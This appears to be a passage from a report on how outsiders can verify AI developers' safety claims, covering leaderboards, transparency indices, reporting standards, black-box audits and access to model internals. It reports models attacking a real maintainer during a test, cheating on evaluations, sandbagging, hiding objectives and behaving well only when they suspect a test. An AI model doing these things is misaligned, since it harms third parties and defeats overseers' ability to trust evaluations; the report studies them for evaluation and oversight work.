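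To measure the advantage, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the gap could easily have been due to chance, but a company that could choose between the scores would publish the higher one. The researchers then submitted two versions of a larger model. The versions had done about equally well in internal tests but scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models between them.

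The advantage grows with the number of versions. With margins of that size, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average, even though no copy was better than the others. If the versions really differed, the company would have more to choose from.

Singh and colleagues could not see the scores of Meta's private versions, so they did not measure how much Meta gained. Several of them worked for Cohere, an AI company that competes on the same leaderboard. The rankings also measure which answers people like, not safety. Still, the experiment with identical copies is convincing because model quality cannot explain the gap. The researchers recommend that the site publish every score permanently and limit the number of private versions, perhaps to three per company at a time. They add that the version on the leaderboard was not guaranteed to be the one available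 to customers, which is also a problem for the identity claim.

### Scoring companies on what they disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies publish about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models that they and others build products on. The latest edition, from December 2025, scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover the data, computing power and other resources used to build the company's main model, 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities and risks, and 36 cover how people use it and what happens afterwards.

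The researchers contacted 23 companies. Seven prepared their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports on six others from public sources, with help from an AI agent. Two people scored each indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then correct or add to the reports, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

The average final score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little reason to seek a high one. That fits poorly with unravelling, in which customers would punish every gap.

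Transparency probably fell between 2024 and 2025, but the 17-point drop in the average score is a poor measure of how much. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. Of the 100 indicators used in 2025, 55 were new, 36 were revisions of old ones and only nine were unchanged. The mix of companies also changed. Some of the decline in openness is real, since AI21 Labs and at least one other company stopped disclosing something they had published before. Companies also became less willing to take part. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of those contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% the year before.

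A company earns a point if its disclosure is specific enough, but scorers do not check whether it is true, so a developer could in principle earn a point by describing a test it never ran. The total does not measure safety either, since a company that openly describes weak safeguards can outscore a careful but secretive one. Each indicator counts equally, so disclosing how much water the final training run used earns as much credit as publishing a risk evaluation.

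The index is more useful for finding particular gaps and pressing companies to fill them. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, but only three published evidence of how well their safeguards work. At least six did not explain how they number and retire versions, which makes the identity claim harder to check. But eight of the 13 now disclose how they protect model weights from theft, some in response to requests made for the index.

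### Standards for reporting a test

Reporting standards are meant to make published results easier to judge and compare. STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues developed with feedback from 23 experts, is a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests in which a model is given a fixed set of questions or tasks. It has 28 criteria, some of which are alternatives to one another, arranged in six groups. A report can satisfy each criterion fully, partly or not at all.

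| Group | What the developer should report | What a reader can then judge |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance (3 criteria) | The threat in question, which scores would indicate or rule out a dangerous ability, and an example question | Whether the test bears on a real danger, and whether the developer chose the pass mark in advance |
| Construction and scoring (9) | The number and type of questions, where the answer key came from, who or what graded the answers, and how reliable the grading was | How far to trust the score |
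| Elicitation (3) | The model version, the active safeguards, and the methods testers used to bring out its full abilities | Whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak effort |
| Performance (3) | Average or maximum scores, margins of error, the number of runs behind them, and results under other conditions | Whether a difference could be chance or depends on the set-up |
| Baseline (5) | How human experts did and under what conditions, or why there is no human comparison and what replaces it | What the score means in practice |
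| Interpretation (5) | The overall conclusion, what would have changed it, expected near-term progress, the time staff had to consider the results, and any notable disagreements | Whether the tests could have led to a different decision |

STREAM does much to fix the lack of a standard form. Under it, for example, a reader of the o3 system card would have learned how the format of the virology test could affect the scores. STREAM also reduces the uncertainty that Dye described, because a developer that did not test other conditions has to say so. If details are too dangerous to publish, the developer can show them to an independent party, which then confirms in the report that it has seen them.

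STREAM only partly reveals discarded attempts. The developer has to give the number of runs included in its published statistics, not the number it carried out. It should also report major variations in the test conditions, which would expose some selection, but it could still run the same test ten times and report the best run as if it were the only one. STREAM also doesn't assess the quality of the test. A thorough report of a badly designed test can get full marks, and readers are supposed to notice the flaws from the details.

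Reed and colleagues, who also helped write STREAM, applied it to three of the most detailed system cards from spring 2025, by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were fully or partly met by at least one card, and seven were met by none. All three cards lacked example questions, full details of elicitation and a clear statement of which results would have changed the conclusion. The companies published these cards before the standard existed, so the gaps are not evidence that they refused to follow it. The comparison suggests that each company could improve a good deal by reporting what the others already do.

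Audit cards, proposed by Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, cover the circumstances of an evaluation. An audit card should explain the evaluators' choices, assumptions and limitations, and answer six questions:

- Who did the work, and what expertise and background do they have?
- What did they evaluate, for what purpose, and what changes to the system would make the findings out of date?
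- How did they run the tests and interpret the scores?
- What access, time, computing power and money did they have?
- How did the developer or another party select them, and who paid?
- Who reviewed the work, and how can readers report errors?

How much weight a reassuring result deserves depends on who did the testing and under what conditions. "We found no dangerous behaviour" is stronger evidence from specialists with months of full access than from a contractor who had a week of black-box access and depends on the developer for their next job.

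Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outside bodies, from 0 to 2 on each item. The reports averaged 1.25 for describing what the evaluators had tested, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for selection and payment. Seventeen of the 20 gave no information on selection and payment. METR's more recent account of the Hugging Face incident did much better on access and payment. An audit card makes missing answers obvious, though it can still contain false ones.

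### The case for publishing anyway

Despite these problems, publication has advantages over private disclosure. Many people can read a public document, including specialists the developer would never have thought to consult. Outsiders added the human scores to Google DeepMind's results and retested OpenAI's models on the harder virology format. Critics also don't need the company's permission, whereas the Hugging Face investigators did. And readers can keep copies, so a company cannot easily deny having made a promise.

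Partnership on AI is a nonprofit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups. Its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* warns that new laws and voluntary commitments increasingly favour private disclosure, which it argues cannot build the trust that public disclosure does. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) asks companies to decide whom each document is for and to make their disclosures easier to compare. Wallace works for Partnership on AI and Allison-Hope advises it.

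Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse of its models describes, among other cases, a surveillance system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards in Mali. Governments and other AI companies can use such cases to look for similar activity. The report is much weaker evidence of how much misuse there is, because it covers only misuse that Anthropic detected and chose to describe.

Publishing more would not solve every problem. As Brundage and colleagues point out, public information rarely shows whether a developer softened or withheld negative findings. Someone with access to the unpublished results has to check that. Documents can also be accurate and consistent but leave out an internal model, so they do little to support the completeness claim.

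## Testing a model from the outside

Outsiders can also produce their own evidence by testing a model with black-box access, which for a public product takes little more than an account. Brundage and colleagues note that most outside assessments still rely on public information and publicly accessible products. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur argue that black-box access is the minimum any auditor should get. This access lets an auditor examine what a system does while the company keeps the design secret, and apply the same tests to systems that work in very different ways.

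### From a threat to a conclusion

The claim that a model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack unaided is too vague to test. "Serious" could mean stealing one person's password or shutting down a hospital, and "unaided" might or might not allow a human to choose the target. Evaluators therefore start by choosing a specific threat. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published a template for arguing that a model lacks offensive hacking abilities (listed in *Updates on AISI's work*). The template starts with ways an attacker could cause harm and uses them to identify "proxy tasks", which any model capable of the attack should be able to do. If the model fails the proxy tasks, it probably cannot carry out the attack either.

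Next, evaluators build the tasks. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated system. A cyber range is a larger simulated network where an attack takes many steps. Short challenges are easy to repeat, but a model that does well on them may lose track of what it is doing in a long attack. Ranges are more like real attacks, though they may have no staff watching for intruders.

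Evaluators then try to bring out the model's best performance, a process called elicitation. They give it tools, try different instructions, switch off safeguards if the developer allows it, and limit how much computing power each attempt can use. Real attackers don't have to keep to that limit, and UK AISI found that raising the usual limits changed how capable agents appeared, how hard a task they could solve and how fast the field seemed to be advancing.

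A score can mislead in both directions, even when the model either retrieves the data or doesn't. A model may cheat and get credit for a skill it lacks, and UK AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. A model may also fail because the task is broken. In one UK AISI task that a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve, the model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service in an attempt to get into the institute's own test systems. A score based only on the result would have recorded this as a failure. To catch cheating, the institute uses an automated monitor, which it checks against examples that people found by hand. It treats the measured cheating rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some attempts.

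Finally, the evaluators turn the scores into a conclusion. Failures are harder to interpret than successes. A model that succeeds on one attempt in ten would still fail ten attempts in a row 35% of the time, and an attacker who could make a hundred attempts with it would almost certainly succeed. Further failures lower the plausible success rate, as in the 3/n calculation for clean records, but only for the combination of instructions, tools and computing power that was tested. Someone with a better method might still succeed.

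Tests of safeguards have the same weakness. In February 2026, UK AISI published an automated technique for finding universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards on many different requests. The technique worked against the best-defended systems. Those systems may have passed every earlier test only because no tester had the technique.

### An audit as a hypothesis test

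Cen and Alur suggest treating an audit as a hypothesis test, the standard statistical method for deciding whether data contradict an assumption. The auditor assumes the company's claim is true and rejects it only if the results would be very unlikely under that assumption. Cen and Alur compare this to a criminal trial, where the court presumes innocence until the evidence is strong enough to convict.

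Suppose a developer claims that its safeguards let through at most 1% of harmful requests, and an auditor sends 300. If the true rate is exactly 1%, about three should get through. The auditor might decide in advance to reject the claim if seven or more do, which would mean rejecting a true claim about 3% of the time. If the true rate is 3%, the test will detect the problem about 80% of the time. If it is 1.5%, which is still 50% over the stated limit, the test will detect it only about 17% of the time. If the audit report gives these figures, readers can judge how strongly a pass supports the developer's claim and how much more they would learn from a larger test.

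An audit's conclusion also depends on its starting assumption. If the auditor presumes that a safety claim is true, a weak test that finds no problems is enough for the claim to be accepted. For a model that might help with a biological attack, a regulator could reasonably presume that the claim is false and require the developer to provide evidence that it is true.

More queries sometimes help an evaluator more than deeper access does. Goyal and colleagues trained automated auditors to estimate how differently a classifier, a program that here sorts inputs into two categories, treated two groups. They studied 1,650 small classifiers and gave the auditors between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate. Extra queries and larger auditing programs improved the estimates more than access to the classifiers' internals did. These classifiers were far simpler than a chatbot, but the result makes sense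 for any question about average behaviour, since the evaluator mostly needs a large enough sample.

### What a model says it would do

An easier method is to ask a model how it would behave, but an incident at UK AISI last July shows why the answer is weak evidence. The institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times across several models, with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says that in ten of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that nine of the ten were among Claude Mythos 5's 43 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says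 that no real-world harm resulted.

The institute's researchers then returned to that run. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) explain in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that agents on long tasks periodically summarise their work so they can continue from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then either let the model carry on in a simulated environment or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

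After about four additions, Mythos 5 wrote more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. With all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 samples.

Six of the seven models in the comparison frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that doing so would harm real people. This gap between what the models said and what they did depends partly on the question, and it was clear in only three models when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real. The experiment covers only hacking challenges, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere. But in these conditions, the answer "that would be wrong" has a likelihood ratio close to 1, because models that attack give it about as readily as a model that would not.

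The answers show that the models could recognise the harm when prompted to consider it, but they often did not consider it while working. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

Opus 5.5 was the only one of the seven models that never attacked. The researchers think this may be partly because it more often suspected it was in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model acts as its developers intend. If so, watching what a model does can mislead an evaluator too.

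### A model that behaves well only in tests

Imagine two models. One always behaves well. The other behaves well whenever it suspects a test, and otherwise does something harmful now and then. The argument that an evaluator with black-box access cannot tell them apart has three premises:

1. The evaluator's only evidence is the transcripts, meaning the inputs and the model's outputs.
2. Whenever the second model suspects a test, it responds exactly as the first would.
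3. The second model suspects a test every time the evaluator sends it something.

If all three hold, both models are equally likely to produce any given set of transcripts. The likelihood ratio is 1, and running more tests does not change it.

Black-box access makes the first premise true by definition, which is one reason evaluators ask to see a model's internals. The second premise has some support, although it looks demanding because one slip would give the model away. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, expects more capable models to be better at concealing their awareness of a test. There is also some experimental evidence from a game whose results UK AISI published in December 2025. One team trained some models to underperform under certain conditions, and another team tried to identify them. Black-box methods failed because the trained models convincingly imitated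 weaker ones.

Evaluators can do the most about the third premise, by making some tests look like real use. Suppose the second model misbehaves in 5% of situations where it does not suspect a test. An undecided evaluator runs 100 independent tests and sees no misbehaviour.

| Tests the second model recognises | Chance that it passes all 100 | Evaluator's confidence that the model always behaves well |
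|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 99% |
| 50% | 8% | 93% |
| 96% | 82% | 55% |
| All | 100% | 50% |

Disguising tests helps a lot, even if the disguises are imperfect, as long as the model doesn't recognise all the tests by the same clue. Suspicion is a problem only if it is more common in tests than in real use, because a model that suspected a test in every conversation would behave well with customers too.

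In tests of ability, the equivalent problem is deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes a model that worked out all the correct answers internally, then deliberately failed the test to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. Sandbagging can hide a skill but cannot fake one, so the possibility of it is a reason to doubt a model's failures but not its genuine successes.

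### How often models notice

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers often look for it in the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but this misses any awareness the model does not write down. IAPS cites tests by UK AISI in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. Opus 4.6 disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. A count of disclosures alone would have suggested that awareness was falling.

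For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used internal signals to measure how far awareness of being tested shaped the model's choices. An investigator with tools for reading those signals reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored the effect from 1 to 10. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or higher, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In UK AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, UK AISI, 2026). The two results are compatible because the tests were different and because a model can wonder whether it is being tested without letting that affect what it does.

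cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. That seems a fair complaint, since readers need such an estimate to decide how far to discount a good result.

In the follow-up to UK AISI's incident, Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, the later Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment evaluation in only 2% of its runs, while the newer Anthropic models raised it much more often. The researchers could not tell how much of the drop came from better training and how much from the models noticing the test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious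 Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about the explanation.

Experiments that change a model's awareness of being tested are better evidence of cause and effect. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that removing this awareness made covert harmful behaviour more common and adding it made such behaviour less common, so ordinary test results would make a model look safer than it is.

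OpenAI found a gap in the other direction, with all six models it studied doing worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in the two settings. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for changed its success rate substantially. Giving it the correct purpose and giving it an incorrect one moved the rate in opposite directions. So an evaluator who knows that a model suspected a test still doesn't know whether the result is too good or too bad, and may need to find out what the model thought the test was measuring.

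### Making tests look real

Making tests more realistic is difficult because small details can give a test away. When UK AISI placed an agent in an isolated environment on its own research platform, the agent identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was, despite initial countermeasures. In the simulated hacking challenges, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues left the model out of their reconstruction of the July incident for a similar reason.

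A developer can also test a new model on real traffic by taking past conversations with customers, removing personal details and having the model write the next reply. Because the conversations are real, the model has few clues that it is being tested. This works well for common requests, but dangerous requests are rare in any sample. It is also harder to do for agents, because once the new model takes a different action from the old one, somebody has to simulate what happens next. Outsiders need the developer's cooperation to use its traffic, or have to rely on conversations that users donate.

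A model that suspects it is being tested can also be wrong. In the July incident, Mythos 5 described real people as simulated and attacked them. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model says its environment is simulated. A developer that dismisses such behaviour because "it knew it was a test" assumes that the model can reliably tell a test from real use.

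### Checking that it is the same model

None of these results helps customers if the company serves them a different model from the one evaluators tested. To check whether two endpoints (the addresses through which software reaches a model) serve the same model, an auditor can send both the same prompts and compare the answers. AI models choose their words partly at random, so two copies of one model will often give different answers, and the auditor has to compare the whole spread of answers from each endpoint.

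One method starts with a measure of how similar two answers are, such as the share of positions where they have the same character. For endpoints A and B, the auditor calculates

D = average similarity within A + average similarity within B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

If both endpoints serve the same model, D should be close to zero. If answers from the same endpoint agree at 60% of positions on average and answers from different endpoints agree at 50%, D is 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.2. To see whether chance could explain this, the auditor shuffles the answers between A and B many times and recalculates D each time. If the real value is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the auditor rejects the assumption that the endpoints serve the same model.

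Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, found that a test comparing a model's answers with those of the original typically detected a changed model 77% of the time, using an average of only ten answers per prompt. They then applied it to 31 commercial endpoints that offered Meta's Llama models, whose weights are public. Eleven gave answers detectably different from those of Meta's original weights. The hosting companies may not have been trying to deceive anyone, since compressing a model to save money also changes its answers. But the results of a safety test on the original model would not automatically apply to the versions their customers were using.

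The researchers in that 2024 study could run the original model themselves, which auditors of most leading models cannot do. When the weights are secret, an auditor can compare only endpoints that the company controls. Their outputs may differ because of hidden instructions or filters added to the product, even when the underlying model is the same, and matching outputs do not rule out differences on prompts the auditor never sent. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that tests using only text outputs were weak at detecting subtle changes and cases where providers substituted another model for only some requests.

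A developer that wanted to cheat could recognise the auditor's account, or the style of the auditor's prompts, and send those requests to a safer model. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. An auditor can buy ordinary accounts under other names, spread the prompts over several weeks and compare the answers with those from the official test account. This makes cheating riskier but cannot prove that every customer gets the tested model. Cryptographic methods aim to provide that proof.

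Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer that answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. In tests on 1,500 small classifiers, access to internal layers was decisive in catching the substitution, and the layers closest to the input helped most.

### The same tests for every company

Outside testers can put rival companies' models through the same tests. Järviniemi and colleagues ran their simulated hacking challenges on models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 32% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7% and GPT-5.5 in none. Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model, did so in 8%, far less often than Mythos 5.

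These figures avoid some of the problems with system cards. Every model was tested on the same 100 scenarios, and a government body, not the developers, reported the results. Results varied widely among each company's models, which suggests that a company's name is a poor guide to how a particular model will behave. Evaluators can repeat such tests when a new model comes out, and they can run many of them on public products without asking permission. However, UK AISI had access to the models' full written reasoning and to versions with the hacking filters switched off, which ordinary customers don't have.

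A low attack rate does not always mean restraint. When GPT-5.5 stopped short of an attack, its reasoning mostly mentioned practical obstacles, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside its task. GPT-5.5 might therefore attack more often where attacking is easier. The high rate for GPT-6 Astra is also hard to interpret, because the model usually thought its surroundings were fake. Since every scenario was a hacking challenge, the results are much weaker evidence about other kinds of misconduct.

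### Permission to test

An outsider with an account still has to accept the company's terms of service. These commonly forbid users to bypass safeguards or reverse-engineer the model, which a safety researcher may need to try. A company that notices can close the account, and the researcher may also worry about a lawsuit. Companies have reasons for these rules. Goyal and colleagues point out that people can use even black-box access to extract training data or to copy a model's abilities into a cheaper one. An automated filter also can't distinguish a researcher testing whether a model will help with a weapon from someone who wants the weapon.

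A safe harbour is a rule that protects people from penalties if they meet certain conditions. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked AI companies to offer two kinds. A legal safe harbour would commit a company not to sue over good-faith safety research, and a technical one would protect the researchers' accounts from suspension. They argued that companies' own researcher access programmes are not an adequate substitute, partly because a company that chooses its researchers can leave out its critics.

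Brundage and colleagues recommend a narrower version, which both policymakers and developers would put in place. It would cover only researchers and auditors who follow established good practice, and someone would still have to be liable when testing causes harm. The liability condition seems sensible after the July incident, because UK AISI was acting in good faith when its test led to an attack on a stranger's software project. But strict conditions could shut out the independent researchers who most need protection, since a large institute can usually negotiate its own terms. A promise not to punish testers also doesn't help people who want to examine a model that the company has never offered to the public.

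## Access to a model's internals

Developers still rarely let evaluators see more than a model's answers. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that outside evaluators often get only black-box access, sometimes with the model's written reasoning, and have days rather than weeks to use it. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

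### What each kind of access adds

A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and then choosing one, partly at random. An evaluator who can read these probabilities can tell how close a model that refused a request came to complying. Suppose a harmful answer would begin with three words to which the model gives probabilities of 1%, 50% and 20%. The probability of that opening is

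0.01 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.001

or one in a thousand. Without the probabilities, the evaluator would need about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing the opening even once.

Activations can show whether a model holds information that it does not state, because the model has to represent that information somewhere to act on it. In one experiment from *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), a model refused to reveal the user's gender, but its activations during the refusal carried strong signals of the correct answer, female. Evaluators often look for such signals with a probe, a small program trained to recognise a pattern in the activations, such as a difference between honest and deceptive replies.

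Anthropic researchers have also trained models to translate activations into ordinary text (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). One copy of the model writes a description of an activation, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that let the second copy do this accurately, but it doesn't require them to be true, and some are partly wrong. For example, a description of an activation from a text about a historical dynasty might name a king whom the text never mentions.

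The translations can still be useful leads. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English request in Russian, the translations suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in other languages. The translations also revealed evaluation awareness that the model had not put into words.

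Further training, or fine-tuning, can show whether a dangerous ability is missing or only dormant. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which a few new examples brought back behaviour that developers had trained a model to avoid. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined public models whose makers had tried to erase hazardous knowledge about hacking. Most of the methods it tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A developer that used one of these methods could sincerely but wrongly claim that its model could not help with an attack.

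A "helpful-only" version of a model, which has its safeguards removed, helps an evaluator tell whether the ordinary model refused a task or was unable to do it. If the ordinary model fails a hacking task and the helpful-only version completes it, the failure shows only that the safeguards worked on that occasion. Charnock and colleagues count this as black-box access, because the evaluator still sees only outputs. The evaluator has to trust that the developer removed the safeguards without weakening the model in other ways.

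With the weights, an evaluator can calculate gradients, which show how small changes in the input would change the output. A program can use these gradients to search for the inputs most likely to make the model fail, whereas a black-box tester has to find them by trial and error. An evaluator can also use the weights to see what training changed. Shone and Dunlap compared the artificial neurons of retrained models with those of the originals, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Having the weights also lets an evaluator compare the model's answers with those of the public product, which would make it much easier to check whether the two are the same model.

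### The argument that black-box access is not enough

When Casper and colleagues published their paper in 2024, voluntary outside audits of leading models relied mainly on examining inputs and outputs. Google had told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues called this claim unsubstantiated.

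The argument for giving evaluators access to a model's internals starts with the fact that they can test only a tiny fraction of possible inputs. They have to guess which ones matter, so they can easily miss a failure that only an unusual input triggers. Without this access, they also cannot study the model separately from the filters around it. And a developer that knows what the tests are can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw.

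Access to a model's internals makes failures easier to find, and the paper's strongest evidence for this is on attacks. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running a white-box method on an open model and then trying the result on the closed models. Evaluators with only black-box access can therefore get some of the benefit by using open models in the same way.

The paper also claimed, more ambitiously, that internals could provide evidence that a failure will not happen. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. To show that it doesn't, an auditor who relies on testing can only collect examples in which it didn't. If no classifier could detect from the model's activations whether the user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence that the model cannot adjust its answers to suit those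 politics. The auditor would still have to consider whether a better classifier would have succeeded. Casper and colleagues acknowledged that methods for interpreting internals were imperfect, and that thoroughly analyzing a large model remained an open problem.

### Two auditing games

One way to test the argument is to hide an objective in a model and see who can find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what the hidden objective was, and three of them found it. Goyal and colleagues point out that a team with the weights and the training data succeeded, while the team that could only send inputs and read outputs did not.

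This supports the case for deeper access, but it does not separate the value of the weights from the value of the training data, which is outside-the-box access. The data probably mattered a lot. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate the same model, agents that could read translated activations could succeed without the training data, which they note was not true in earlier work. The 2025 game also included no innocent models designed to look suspicious, so it did not test how often the teams would raise false alarms.

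*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a UK AISI game in which a team of evaluators examined five models. Two deliberately underperformed on some tests, and three were innocent. The team spent 160 person-hours on transcripts, prompts and activation probes, but classified only one model correctly. It suspected all three innocent models and concluded that the only model fit to deploy was one of the sandbaggers. The probes had correctly signalled deception in a sandbagging model, but they also reacted to harmless habits such as overusing double negatives, and the team did not trust them enough to use them as evidence.

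In a second phase, the evaluators could train the models further. Training on a single correct demonstration of a test question restored a sandbagger's full performance on that test. The same training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging, so a higher score did not prove that a model was. The team got two of the five right in the end, partly because it ran out of time to try the method on every model and test.

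For the capability claim, restoring the ability matters more than catching the deception. To learn what a model could do in an attack, an evaluator needs its best score, whatever caused the earlier low one. But demonstrations of other tasks did not restore the ability, so the evaluator needs a correct example of the right kind of task, which may be hard to find for an attack that nobody has carried out. Taylor and colleagues also warn that the ability might be harder to restore in a model that learned to sandbag without anyone intending it than in the models they built for the game.

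### When black-box tools did better

A larger experiment complicates the case for access to internals. For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and trained the models not to disclose these behaviours. An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The researchers counted the investigation as a success if any guess was right.

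The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58% of the time with the best tool, which was black-box. With that tool, a second AI model wrote many varied openings, and the model under investigation continued them as plain text, outside the usual chat format. None of the five white-box tools did as well. On models with the most effective training against confessing, the white-box tools lowered the agent's success rate by nearly four percentage points on average.

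Some of this reflects the agent's weaknesses. One white-box tool, a sparse autoencoder, breaks activations down into recognisable concepts. When the agent investigated a model that cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected answers, the autoencoder correctly identified concepts about the format of programming competitions. The agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Misleading output from other tools distracted it from questions that would have worked. A more capable investigator might make better use of the same evidence, and the tools have improved since the study came out in February.

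Still, Sheshadri and colleagues give evaluators good reason not to assume that white-box access is better. They also show that "black-box" can describe very different levels of access. The most successful tools needed controls that a normal chat window does not offer, such as writing the beginning of the model's reply. A developer could grant those controls without revealing anything about the model's internals.

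### Exchanging access for data and computing power

Goyal and colleagues tried to measure how far an auditor can make up for limited access with other resources. They trained probes to act as auditors and varied how much of the target model the probe could access, how many queries it had, and how large the probe was. They scored each combination and drew level curves through those with equal scores. A sloping curve shows that an auditor can exchange one resource for another. If a curve runs parallel to the axis for one resource, having more of that resource does not change the score.

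The probes had access first to the model's final output and then, moving inwards, to its hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output. Goyal and colleagues repeated the experiment on three tasks.

In the first test, on fairness, queries and computing power mattered more than access to the model's internals. With a reasonably large probe, extra queries cut the average error in the estimated gap between two groups by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. Access to internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

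The second task was to detect falsified responses, which the simulated developer had taken from a different input. The measure of success was AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen falsified response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.50. Probes that saw only the classifier's yes-or-no predictions scored 0.50, however many queries they had. On average, access to the classifier's raw score added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05, while the layer in between added almost nothing. Full access therefore brought the score to about 0.69. The task required internals, but detection was still far from reliable with them.

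For the third task, detecting lies, the researchers used four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Users asked whether statements were true, and the models had hidden instructions either to answer honestly or to deceive. The researchers counted a reply as a lie if a model told to deceive gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. The probe received the question and the reply, but not the instructions.

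| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

An auditor with 100 transcripts and access to one hidden layer did slightly better than one with 3,000 transcripts and no access to hidden layers. Nearly all the benefit of access came from the layer closest to the output, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less on average. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

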